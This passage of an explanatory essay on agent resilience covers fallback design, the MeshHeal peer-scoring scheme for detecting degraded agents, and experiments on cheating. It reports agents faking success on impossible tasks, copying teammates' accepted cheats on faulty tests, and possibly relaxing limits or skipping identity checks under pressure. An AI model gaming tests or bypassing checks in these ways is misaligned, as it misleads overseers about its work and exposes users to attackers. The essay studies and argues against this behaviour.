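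*Graceful degradation and configuration management*, guidance from Amazon's cloud-computing business, AWS, extends this approach to agents. It recommends monitoring each stage of an agent's work separately, because a rise in the overall error rate doesn't show which stage is failing. It also recommends using alarms that combine several signals to trigger a degraded mode automatically, and introducing new settings gradually, with an automatic return to the old ones if something goes wrong. AWS sells the products the guidance suggests, and the guidance reports no trial results.

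The alternative is to let the agent improvise. *Agency is the New Resilience*, an essay from GitHub's research group, GitHub Next, describes three things an agent can do that a conventional program usually can't: rewrite a request after a service changes its format, search for a file that has moved, and notice when an error message contains the information it needed. Engineers can help by writing detailed error messages, much as Jang and colleagues did by listing the available tools.

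GitHub Next is right that no list of fallbacks will cover every moved file or changed format. But its claim that we can predict where agents will end up, "At their goal", is too optimistic. It holds only if the goal is reachable and faking success is no easier than achieving it, and *ImpossibleBench* shows what can happen when these conditions don't hold. In the essay's main example, which has the same weakness, a user asks an agent to search old emails and photographs for a graduation date and reply with only the date. If the agent finds nothing conclusive, it cannot say in that format that its answer is a guess.

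Improvisation can also create a security vulnerability. Suppose an agent must confirm a customer's identity before changing an address, and the identity service stops responding. A fallback that skips the check would let honest customers change their addresses, but an attacker could get past the check by overloading the service. Treating an error as a success is similarly risky. If the error means that a file's digital signature is invalid, an agent that reads the file anyway may follow instructions that someone has tampered with.

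The better design is to let agents choose their methods but not change the checks. An agent could decide where else to look for a missing file. In the address example, it could keep answering general questions but refuse to change the address until the identity service returned. The identity check would be a fixed requirement, as collision avoidance should be in a car. Engineers would also fix the time limits, the spending limits and the duty to report unfinished work, because an agent under pressure to finish has a reason to relax all of these.

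### Groups in which some agents get worse

Safeguards that respond to errors will miss an agent that keeps replying normally but does worse work. Engineers call this a gray failure. It could happen if an agent's memory becomes outdated or its provider changes the underlying model. *MeshHeal* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, September 2026) presents a way for groups of agents to detect such failures without a central manager.

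Whenever an agent contributes to a task, a neighbour with the same skills scores its work three times from 0 to 1. If the median is 0.4 or lower, or the scores differ widely, two reviewers score the work, compare their reasons and score it again. If their new average is 0.4 or lower, the group writes a replacement before passing the task on. This protects the current task even before anyone knows whether the agent has a lasting problem.

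To find lasting problems, the system compares each agent with healthy neighbours doing the same kind of work. An agent's shortfall is its neighbours' average score minus its own, and the system averages the most recent eight. It then calculates

z = (agent's average shortfall − healthy neighbours' median) / spread among healthy neighbours.

If an agent's average shortfall is 0.40, the neighbours' median is 0.02 and the spread is 0.10, then z is 3.8. When z is 1.2 or more, the system sends all of the agent's work to two reviewers. When z is 2 or more twice in a row, the system isolates the agent by giving it no more ordinary work. It still gives the isolated agent an occasional test task, so that the agent can return to ordinary work if it has recovered.

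Chen and colleagues tested groups of six agents and weakened two of them by replacing gpt-oss-120B with a far smaller model. MeshHeal answered 83.9% of questions correctly and used about 51,000 tokens per task. The best alternative, Symphony, which makes several plans and takes a vote, scored 80.7% and used 115,000. In a longer trial where agents declined and recovered at different times, the two systems were almost equally accurate, but MeshHeal used less than half as many tokens. MeshHeal took about 8 tasks to isolate one agent and 12 to isolate the other, and about 45 tasks to restore each after it recovered.

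Comparing agents with one another has advantages over a fixed pass mark, which wrongly isolated all four healthy agents in one test. But Chen and colleagues did not test a weakness of this method, which is that the same faulty update could reach every agent. The agents would then all decline together, so their shortfalls would stay near zero and none would look unusual. This would be a common-cause failure, like the ice that blocked all three speed probes on Flight 447. A few fixed questions with known answers would help detect it.

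Agents that share work can also copy each other's cheating. In Vaid's experiments with impossible coding tasks, agents could see their teammates' earlier submissions. Among agents running GPT-5.6 Luna, 94% cheated after seeing a cheat that the system had accepted, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of 172 agents that saw a cheat in the record still cheated. By contrast, Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases, even when it could see an accepted cheat.

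Honest reports also reduced cheating among other agents. In networks of 256 agents, 30% were cheating three rounds after the first cheat began to spread, compared with 12% when honest agents posted warnings that the test was faulty. MeshHeal replaces bad work before other agents build on it, which might also slow the spread because later agents would never see the cheat. However, Chen and colleagues tested MeshHeal only on agents that had become less able, and a reviewer that sees the cheat might copy it.
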